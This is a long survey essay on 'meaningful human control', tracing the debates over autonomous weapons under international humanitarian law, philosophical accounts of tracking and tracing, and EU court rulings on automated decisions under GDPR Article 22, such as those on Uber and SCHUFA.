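### How large is one attack?

The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful", because IHL attaches its main duties to attacks. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, choose their means with care, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The NGO Article 36 took this to mean that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

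However, one attack may hit several objects, and the law doesn't specify how far apart they can be. Moyes gave the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group. This seems reasonable if the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows. As the area grows, she eventually knows too little about it to make a legal assessment. A state that wanted more autonomy could avoid this problem by calling the whole operation one attack. A human would then make one legal judgement where the law had previously required many, and the state could say it had followed the law throughout.

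This risk weakens the argument that existing law and national weapons reviews are enough, because if autonomous weapons change what counts as an attack, they also change the test that reviewers apply to them.

### Sharkey, Horowitz and Scharre, and Crootof

Academics and policy analysts soon proposed more definite standards. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranked weapons by how a human supervises them. His chapter *Staying in the Loop* (2016) has five levels:

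1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey thought that, ideally, a human would deliberate before any attack. He would accept a list of targets if the human really deliberated about each choice, but he rejected the other arrangements, including the one in which a human has to approve every target. He argued from psychology that people tend to think quickly and automatically unless something makes them deliberate, and that a machine's suggestion makes it easy not to. A time limit on the veto is worse, because the weapon fires if the human hesitates.

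Sharkey's committee also wanted the commander to have full awareness of the situation in the target area and the means to abort the attack quickly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre thought this was too much to ask, remarking in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that people have used weapons without perfect real-time awareness of the target area since at least the catapult. A standard that would condemn most of the weapons armies already use lawfully does not identify what is new about autonomy.

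Their own standard has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, must ensure that they can control it effectively. This is fairly close to US government policy, which isn't surprising, since Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre 2023, introduction).

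The two standards differ most clearly when an operator has 20 seconds to approve a target on her screen. Sharkey would reject this setup whoever the operator is. Horowitz and Scharre would want to know what she can learn in that time. Twenty seconds might be enough for a warship in open sea, but probably not for a van in a town.

The sensor-fused shell is harder to place on Sharkey's scale because its level depends on what counts as the target. It belongs on his best level if the target is the column of vehicles that the commander aimed at, since she deliberated about it in advance, but on his worst if the target is the particular vehicle that the shell strikes, since a program selected it without her. Sharkey therefore needs an answer to the question that Article 36 raised about the size of an attack. Horowitz and Scharre need one too, because an operator can't know enough about "the target"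 until someone decides what it is.

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that vagueness helped explain why so many states liked a phrase they couldn't define. Supporters of a ban could take it to rule out autonomous weapons, while sceptics could take it to describe what careful armies already do. Article 36 had intended something like this. In *Human control and autonomous weapons*, it said it had left the details open "so as to foster conversation and agreement", and in another analysis it called the phrase a "placeholder".

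Crootof warned that if the phrase "meaningful human control" were left entirely open, states might settle on a meaning that weakened existing protections for civilians. She therefore proposed that no interpretation should fall below the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in international humanitarian law (IHL). Under her proposal, an army could not excuse an indiscriminate strike by showing that a human had approved it.

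This minimum is sensible and almost any state could accept it, but for that reason it resolves few of their disagreements. States that consider IHL sufficient already accept it. It also depends on the meaning of "attack", so it would offer less protection if states began to treat whole operations as single attacks.

### Three reasons for wanting a human

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives three reasons for requiring such control: compliance with the law, accountability and human dignity. These reasons lead to different answers about how close a human should be to a strike.

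On the first ground, a human has to be close enough to the attack to make the legal judgements. She has to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. She could do this before launch if the area is small, the time is short and the weapon is predictable. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell at a column of tanks in the desert may meet this requirement even if she never sees the vehicle it hits. In a town she probably couldn't, because the situation would change too fast. On this ground, the human's role also depends partly on technology, since a more predictable weapon lets her decide from further away.

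Accountability requires a person who chose to use the weapon and understood what it was likely to do. That person can be far from the strike in time and distance. A general who sends out a weapon knowing that it often mistakes buses for tanks is a better candidate for blame than the operator who watches the screen. The operator at the fire button is closer to the strike, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a mistake she had no means of noticing. Philosophers later formalized this idea as the tracing condition, under which a system's actions must lead back to a person who understands them.

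The argument from dignity requires the closest human involvement in decisions to kill. The objection is that nobody should die because a machine matched them to a pattern, even if the killing is lawful and a commander answers for it. Article 36 asked in 2013 whether a decision to kill can rest on broad parameters that a machine applies mechanically, without anyone deliberating. If it can't, a human has to consider the particular person or people the weapon is about to kill, and a small search area or a reliable sensor can't replace that. Bygrave found a similar concern behind the European rule on automated decisions.

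Older weapons pose a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't consider each soldier in it, yet few people think this alone makes artillery unacceptable. A defender of the argument could reply that the gunner's side at least decided to attack those soldiers, whereas nobody decides whom a roaming weapon will kill. That difference is real, but for a weapon like the sensor-fused shell it is one of degree. The argument also doesn't apply when no people are targeted, as when a ship's defences shoot down a missile. The campaigners and the Pentagon have similar positions on such cases, because the directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems has always excluded humans as targets.

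### The American objection

The United States never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous. This objection is weak because the word the United States prefers, "appropriate", is also subjective and ambiguous, but it had a stronger objection as well.

The United States set out its view in August 2018, in a working paper for the CCW on human-machine interaction. It argued that a weapon should carry out the commander's intentions with lawful results, and that control is a means to that end, which more control doesn't always serve. A soldier who aims an unguided rocket by hand exercises more manual control than one who fires a homing missile, but the missile is more likely to hit only the intended target. If states fixed a minimum level of manual control, they might keep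 less accurate weapons in use and more civilians might die. The United States also distinguished control from judgement. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement if she approved its recommendations by reflex.

The United States and Article 36 gave nearly the same example of an operator and agreed that her role was inadequate, but they disagreed about the remedy. The US wanted the level of human involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation, while Article 36 wanted states to agree on elements that every weapon must have.

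Article 36 had already published most of a reply. In 2016 Moyes argued that IHL is addressed to humans, and that a machine which applies force to certain heat patterns is carrying out a process whose results a commander has to anticipate. However accurate the machine is, it isn't applying the law. He stressed that this argument doesn't depend on what future weapons will be able to do. On this view the law itself requires a human's legal judgement, so a state can't replace that judgement by showing that its weapons produce good results.

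"Lawful effects" is also a difficult goal because whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive in relation to the military advantage is at least partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a missile hit the right vehicle. Article 36 observed in its April 2013 paper that nobody can say where the tipping point lies, and that legal experts and states disagree about it. A weapon's designers therefore have no agreed set of right answers to test it against. They would have to build in someone's judgement about proportionality, made in advance for situations that person hasn't seen.

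This reply works well against the idea that machines could take over the legal judgements, but less well against the American position, because Directive 3000.09 also requires human judgement over the use of force. The US could accept everything Moyes wrote about the law and still deny that a fixed standard of control would protect civilians. That is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between a missile defence system and a drone over a city. The American argument does not answer the objection based on dignity, though. If being killed by a machine's choice is wrong in itself, better accuracy reduces the number of wrongful deaths without making the remaining ones acceptable.

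In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre described this disagreement in legal terms. Some people see meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armies follow existing law. Others think it should be an additional legal requirement, alongside distinction and proportionality. Only the second view necessarily requires a treaty.

### The guiding principles of 2019

After three informal meetings, the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to continue the discussions. It works by consensus, so any state taking part can block a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises its reports. In 2018 the group listed possible principles and recorded four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, or no new legal measures. In 2019 it added a principle on human-machine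 interaction, bringing the total to 11, but still couldn't choose between the options. The CCW's parties endorsed the 11 principles that November.

None of the principles contains the phrase "meaningful human control". Under the first, IHL applies fully to all weapons systems. Under the second, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons, protection against hacking and theft, civilian uses of the technology, and the need to avoid anthropomorphising it. The word "control" appears in a principle on accountability, under which such weapons should be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control. But a clear chain of command does not ensure meaningful control, because the operator at the end of it may just press a button whenever a light comes on.

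The principle the group added in 2019 comes closest to Article 36's demand. It states that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The principle treats human involvement as a way to ensure lawful use, as the United States had argued, and requires no minimum level of involvement.

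Supporters of a stricter rule did gain acceptance from all the states involved, including those that wanted no new law, that human responsibility must remain. The group's 2019 report also concluded that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of such weapons is lawful. But "judgement" was the United States' term, and for the next several years the GGE negotiated over whether to add "control" alongside it.

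## 2018 to 2023: precise definitions of meaningful human control

Early proposals on weapons, such as Article 36's list of elements, covered what a person needs in order to have control but did not define control itself. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from an older question in moral philosophy about when people are responsible for what they do. They wanted a definition that engineers could design for and that would cover cars and automated decisions as well as weapons.

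### Guidance control

They based their account on a compatibilist theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Responsibility depends on whether a person has "guidance control", which in turn depends on the process that led to the action. The process must be the person's own, and it must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fairly wide range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it.

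Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and accept that she ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. She lacks guidance control because her phobia stops her from acting on a reason she recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but still lack guidance control, because the process behind his decisions isn't his own. Owning a process doesn't require controlling every step of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, so he is still responsible for the result.

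Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treated the machine as part of the process by which people decide. When a bank uses a credit model, the process includes the model, the screen, the loan officer and the bank's rules. They turned Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions, called tracking and tracing, that the whole process must meet.

### Tracking

To meet the tracking condition, a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed something else had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, because the mercury would have stood higher if the room had been warmer. For a loan system, the condition comes to roughly this:

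- If there were sufficient reason to grant the loan, the system would grant it.
- If there were not, the system would refuse it.

Both statements are about what would happen, so a good record doesn't prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It scored well by responding to snow, which appeared in most of its training photos of wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

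The system has to track both facts and reasons. A weapon should detect whether there are children at the target, and it should change its behaviour if the commander's reasons for attacking change.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same reasoning to systems that many people build and use. They require at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

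At least one person must meet both halves of the condition. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions about using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they have had too little training. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

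A regulation that only names the commander as responsible wouldn't fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to identify someone to blame afterward.

### Why nobody has to approve each action

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, held that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed, arguing that a person can exercise control through an earlier decision, just as the driver's responsibility can rest on a choice he made hours before the crash. On their account, a commander who understands a weapon and sends it only where it will respond to her reasons controls what it does there.

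In practice their account was less permissive than this suggests. They thought the robotic systems of 2018 could not distinguish civilians from fighters well enough, and would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They also doubted that commanders could assess everything existing procedures required.

Engineers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the environment. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control on a road that cyclists can't enter. The bank could similarly send unusual applications straight to a person, without scoring them first.

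Unlike data protection law, the account therefore does not depend on whether a person takes part in each decision. A bank with no loan officers could in principle satisfy both conditions, although its decisions would be solely automated under the GDPR, while a bank whose officer reads every file could fail both.

### Two failures at the bank

Suppose the loan officer decides every application herself, takes as long as she likes, and has no manager who can overrule her. The bank's files show that a payment didn't arrive but not why. Two applicants have identical incomes and histories, except that one forgot to pay and the bank lost the other's payment. The model gives both the same low score, the officer sees identical files, and she refuses both. Her decisions don't reflect the different reasons for the missing payments, so tracking fails despite her full authority and unlimited time. To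 fix this, the bank has to record its own errors in the file or ask applicants what happened before she decides.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a similar case devised by Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a human resources executive, has the final say over hiring. He rejects an applicant called April on the advice of an accredited system that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. He had good reason to trust the system and no access to its reasoning. April has been wronged, but Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and hasn't revealed any prejudice of his own.

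Now suppose the bank corrects its files, and the model's results respond to the right reasons for the applicants it actually gets. The software company's engineers know the model would misjudge people with seasonal incomes, but they assume the bank handles those applicants separately. The loan officer and the head of lending accept responsibility for the bank's decisions but believe the model works for everyone. The bank's customers are mostly office workers, so the problem has never come up.

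The outputs are sound, but nobody meets the tracing condition. If the bank opens a branch in a seaside resort, the engineers won't hear about it, and the bank's staff will see no reason to stop using the model there. One honest conversation between the company and the head of lending might fix this, but someone has to know it is needed, and nobody would learn that from the bank's results so far.

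### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a mostly Delft-based group of engineers, designers and philosophers, tried to do so in *Meaningful human control* (preprint 2021, journal version 2023). They brainstormed what would bring the two conditions about and grouped the results into four properties, which they did not test experimentally. Their examples are an automated car and a hiring system that scores video interviews and passes everyone above a threshold to the next round.

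The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automation may drive, based on what the car can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought to do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but that isn't an acceptable use. The bank's domain might cover consumer loans to people with at least a year of records, and rule out guessing whether an applicant is pregnant. People will disagree about such boundaries, so the designers should consult those affected, and they may conclude that nobody should use AI for the task.

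Humans and machines should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, employers, applicants and the system need to use the same definition of "competence". At the bank, a score might represent the chance that an applicant misses three payments in a year. An officer who treats it as a measure of honesty will misuse it, even if it is accurate.

The third property is that the person in charge shouldn't have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time, which overlap with the conditions for an effective overseer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager with final authority over hiring who "merely" signs off on the system's recommendations. He has more authority than he is able to use, and if the company blames him for a discriminatory result, it is treating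 him as a scapegoat.

Finally, there should be links in both directions between the system's actions and people's decisions. Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences, such as setting the pass mark, should know at the time that they are responsible for those consequences. Given any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind it, which requires logs of decisions about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which required a person with the relevant understanding but not a record. A regulator would probably prefer the stricter version because she can inspect a log but not a person's understanding.

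### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable consequence that if a commander knows a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, and the weapon does what she wants, it is under meaningful human control. By the same reasoning, a bank that wanted to refuse single mothers would be in control of a model that reliably refused them.

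They reply that control is necessary for good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. This is reasonable, because people are often fully responsible for doing wrong. But it leaves the applicant with little protection, and it fits poorly with a definition that mentions the "relevant" moral reasons, since the applicant's own interest in a fair decision seems to be one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat relevance as a moral question that people can disagree about while still accepting the condition.

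Herman Veluwenkamp, who helped propose the four properties, has tried to narrow the question. He argues that systems should track normative reasons (facts that actually count in favour of an action) rather than motivating reasons (whatever moves someone to act). A bank's prejudice is only a motivating reason, so this would resolve the case of the single mothers. But Kozlovski objects that it goes too far in other cases. A gambling addict may tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. His reasons are bad, but it's doubtful that the car should refuse to go. A moral operational design domain could help by excluding a passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

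Veluwenkamp also found a problem with his own proposal. Many moral theories hold that a good reason is a reason for everyone. If an applicant's ability to repay is a reason to grant the loan, it is the same reason for the officer, the bank and the software company, so knowing that a system tracks this reason doesn't help us identify which of them is in control. He thinks the most plausible solution is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

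In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's intention to steer right is close to it, or "proximal", while her plan to get home safely is "distal". According to Kozlovski, they suggested that a car should follow a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her wish to drive conflicts with safety.

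*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that send messages and schedule meetings for people. Such an agent can track its user's proximal reasons perfectly but fail to track the distal ones. The same could happen at the bank if the software carries out every click of an officer hurrying to clear her queue, even though she and the bank both want to lend fairly.

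Lucy's case shows how much this account can differ from the legal idea of a human who intervenes. The car overrules the driver, and on this account that puts it under better human control. If the bank's software blocked a hasty refusal, it might track human reasons better, but the officer would lose some of the authority the Article 29 Working Party required her to have.

Kozlovski's main objection to all of these proposals is that reasons sometimes don't settle a decision, even when everyone agrees on what they are. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither is better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The bank might face a similar choice between an applicant with a small, steady income and one with a larger but irregular income. It could give each reason a numerical weight and calculate an answer,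 but the weights would have no basis in the reasons themselves.

This also makes tracing harder. "Her income is steady" is a reason to lend to the first applicant, but it doesn't explain why the bank preferred her to the second. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but lists some options, including a system that detects such cases and refers them to a person. That would give the loan officer a useful job, but if such cases are as common as he believes, she might have to handle most of the applications.

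### Does tracking come in degrees?

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, notes that it isn't clear whether the 2018 account is all-or-nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking a necessary condition, which a system either meets or doesn't, but they also write that designers may need a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds, and that the threshold should depend on the context. For example, they would expect a care robot to respond better to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

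The most natural interpretation is that responsiveness comes in degrees and someone has to choose the threshold. The bank could measure responsiveness with pairs of invented applicants. Suppose it creates 200 pairs in which the applicants differ only in whether the bank caused a missed payment, a difference that should always change the decision. If the decision changes in 170 pairs, the system tracks that reason 85% of the time. But a system that reacted to every difference would score perfectly on this test, so the bank also needs pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a first name, where the decision should never change.

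Each of these figures is informative about one reason. Combining them into a single score is much harder, because someone has to decide how much a failure on missed payments matters compared with a failure on names. The test also covers only the reasons its designers thought of.

### Robbins: one phrase, several ideas

In 2023, the philosopher Scott Robbins made a broader criticism, which Liu and Xu report, by examining each of the phrase's three words. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be qualified for the task, or the control, which must be more than pressing a button. It may also refer to the meaningful things in life, which humans should decide for themselves. The "human" could be the designer, the operator, the government or the person subject to the decision, and each could control different things, from the training data to the uses that society permits.

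Robbins mostly wanted designers to state which definition of meaningful human control they mean. Many of the definitions are compatible, but some lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. In lending, one of his examples, a model that learns from past loans may form its own unreadable rules about who deserves credit. For Robbins, humans have then lost control over something meaningful, because the machine has set the standard. Yet the model would meet the tracking condition if its decisions varied with the relevant reasons. He interprets that condition as describing human-like control, which a machine could exercise with no human involved in the particular decision.

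A defender of the Delft account can answer that tracing requires a human. This only partly meets the objection, because that person has to understand what the system can do, but not necessarily how it reaches each result. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio as writing in 2024 that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility. For a decision about who deserves a loan, Robbins would presumably want more than tracing requires.

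He is also right that the person subject to the decision needs separate attention. Both original conditions could hold even if the applicant cannot contest a refusal or even explain a missed payment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly address this by counting applicants' reasons when drawing the moral boundaries and by noting that job candidates are badly placed to represent themselves without a feedback mechanism.

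### Turning the conditions into tests

Most attempts to test the conditions come from research on driving, where the relevant reasons are fairly easy to list. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes an earlier scheme that classifies drivers' reasons as moral, strategic, tactical or operational. Obeying traffic rules is a moral reason, going home is strategic, overtaking is tactical, and steering is operational. Tracking fails if, for example, a driver wants a smooth lane change and the car makes one that she finds abrupt.

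In 2025, Suryana and colleagues used both conditions to analyse interviews with Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study covered 103 users and found gaps between what they expected and what the car did. It also found that they did not consistently follow the rules for using the car. The 2026 summary adds that the method shows where control fails but doesn't produce a compliance score, and that it has to be adapted to each new case.

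Drivers' reports may differ from their behaviour, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour in a driving simulator. In one arrangement it studies, the driver gets full control whenever she turns the wheel with some force. Comparing the two kinds of data matters for tracing, because a driver who wrongly feels in control may accept responsibility for a car she misunderstands.

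*CARE-Drive* (2026) tests tracking more directly. It gives explicit human reasons to vision-language models, which process images and text together, and checks whether the models' driving decisions respond to those reasons in a systematic and interpretable way. The test uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose internals nobody can inspect. A regulator could test a bank's credit model the same way without asking the software company to reveal its code. However, this would test only the model, not the whole system, which includes the officer and the bank's rules.

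Tracing is harder to test because it depends on what someone understands. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes a documentation check for philosophers who write with AI. They keep a log of individual decisions and the reasoning behind them, and submit an account arguing that the log shows they understood and endorsed the result. The bank could ask its head of lending for something similar, but she would write the account herself and could copy the model's limits from the manual. It might be better to show her some unfamiliar applications, including a few from people with seasonal incomes, and ask her to predict where the model will go wrong.

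## 2018 to 2026: courts and legislators test the human's role in data protection law

The Working Party's 2018 guidelines did not make clear how much a reviewer has to do for her involvement to count. Courts in several EU countries soon had to decide this, mostly in disputes about work, benefits and credit.

Some early decisions did not depend on how well a human reviewer did her job. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible benefit and tax fraud. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the court gave no opinion on whether these flags were automated decisions under the GDPR, because it was testing the Dutch law against the human right to private life. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because the company made automated decisions about its riders without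 the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber accused several drivers from Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts, so they could no longer work through the app. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, arguing that software had dismissed them.

Uber replied that software only raised the suspicion. It said its specialist risk team then investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation, which it thought the drivers had not adequately rebutted, and held that the decisions were not solely automated. The court found that software alone temporarily blocked drivers under suspicion, but considered the block too brief to affect them significantly. On the same day it ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose system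 deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human involved.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's human reviewers played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to dismiss drivers, and that Article 22 therefore applied. On paper, the reviewers had more authority than most, since they could clear a driver and either of them could prevent a dismissal by disagreeing. But Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome. For example, they had not talked to the drivers before closing the accounts.

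Both courts assessed the same procedure and differed mainly over who had to prove what. The District Court accepted Uber's description unless the drivers could refute it, which they could hardly do because they had never seen the team at work. The Court of Appeal expected Uber to supply evidence of what the team had done, as Lazcoz and de Hert had proposed. This seems fairer because only Uber has the records.

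The Court of Appeal did not say what evidence would have been enough. If Uber had shown that its team cleared 30 of every 100 drivers the software flagged and kept notes of its reasons, it would have been hard to call the team's role symbolic. If the team had cleared one driver in 1,000, the software might have been very accurate or the team very deferential, and a court would have needed to look at individual files to find out which.

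The drivers won information about the logic behind the decisions, but did not get their jobs back. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not properly complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000 in penalties.

### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort jobseekers into three groups with a statistical model. The model estimated their chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education, health and previous jobs. The top group was for people with at least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within seven months, and the bottom group was for people with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS meant to spend most on the middle group because it thought expensive help such as training would make the most difference there.

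A counsellor would see the result and discuss it with the jobseeker, and could move her to another group. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited use of the system from the start of 2021. It found that the profiling lacked a sufficient legal basis, and worried that counsellors with little time would routinely adopt the results.

The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court held that the decisions would not be solely automated, because the counsellor had the final say and the AMS had instructed and trained its staff to question the model's results.

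This ruling relied on the counsellor's powers and instructions. Little other evidence existed, because the AMS had tested the system but not yet introduced it nationwide. The same evidence would have supported the same ruling even if a counsellor had ten minutes per jobseeker and never moved anyone to a different group. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had changed the test.

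### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks, shops and phone companies. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only informed the lenders, who made the loan decisions themselves.

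German law had supported this position. In 2014, under the old Directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a score is not an automated decision if it merely gives a human a basis for the final decision. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's case, doubted that this was right under the GDPR and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reached this result in three steps:

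1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, because it covers any act that can affect a person in many ways.
2. SCHUFA's calculation is profiling, and nobody disputed that a machine does it alone.
3. The score affects the applicant significantly. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

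The court also wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, they could not get one from the agency, because it would not be the decision-maker, or from the lender, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The court also settled an older dispute by agreeing with the Working Party that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

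### From the reviewer's powers to the score's influence

Until SCHUFA, courts mostly asked whether the human reviewer had the authority and competence to change the result, as the Working Party's guidelines suggest. Under SCHUFA, they start from the score and ask how much the outcome depends on it.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same loan officer. Suppose her bank buys scores from an agency. She reads every file, has plenty of time, and may grant any loan, but she trusts the agency and in practice refuses everyone with a score below 40. The Working Party's criteria would probably count her as meaningfully involved. Under SCHUFA, the agency has already made the decision when it calculates a score of 39. To change that, the bank would have to change how she uses the score, because giving her more authority would have no effect.

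In the Austrian case, the Supreme Administrative Court extended this reasoning to a score that an organisation calculates for its own staff. The counsellor's final say was not decisive, because the model's result could still largely determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had to reconsider the case and assess how far the counsellors' decisions would depend on the result. The extension matters for the bank that runs a purchased model itself, because the SCHUFA judgment concerned only a score that one company sends to another.

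### What SCHUFA leaves open

The Court of Justice did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The English translation may also be a little weak. The case was in German, and the test in the German text is whether the contract depends on the score "maßgeblich", which means something like "decisively". A lender that gives the score half the weight in its decision might draw on it strongly without depending on it decisively.

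The Court of Justice also didn't explain how to measure a score's influence. The Wiesbaden court had found that low scores almost always led to refusals, but agreement between a score and a decision doesn't show that the score caused the decision. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, it could test the score's influence by giving the same 100 files to officers who can't see the scores. If they refuse 95, the score has made little difference. If they refuse 60, the score probably accounts for more than a third of the refusals. An applicant's lawyer would see 98 refusals in both cases. The bank clearly draws strongly on the score only in the second case, but on the finding that satisfied the Court of Justice, it might look just as dependent in the first.

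If the score is the decision, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It normally has no contract with the applicant, but a national law could permit the scoring. The Court of Justice seriously doubted that Germany's existing provision on scoring was valid, and left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Even if the agency finds an exception, it isn't clear who should provide the human intervention. An agency employee could correct the score, but the decision to grant the loan would belong to the bank's loan officer, who couldn't change the score and might not know what was wrong with it. An applicant with a letter about a missed payment may need to reach both people.

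SCHUFA settles when a decision counts as automated but not what a human reviewer should add. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), an essay by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, asks what about human intervention makes a decision legitimate under Article 22. They suspect that a person's mere presence may be largely symbolic, and ask whether the benchmark should be the quality of decisions and their error rates or something else. They also object to assuming that a human is always the safer choice, since that assumption could protect bad practices just because people follow them. The court's test doesn't resolve these questions, because a bank could avoid it by having officers ignore the score and decide on instinct, without necessarily making better decisions.

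### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a person must be told

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the organisation reached it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she lacked the necessary financial standing. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, and the dispute over how much she could learn went on for years.

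Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people couldn't use either.

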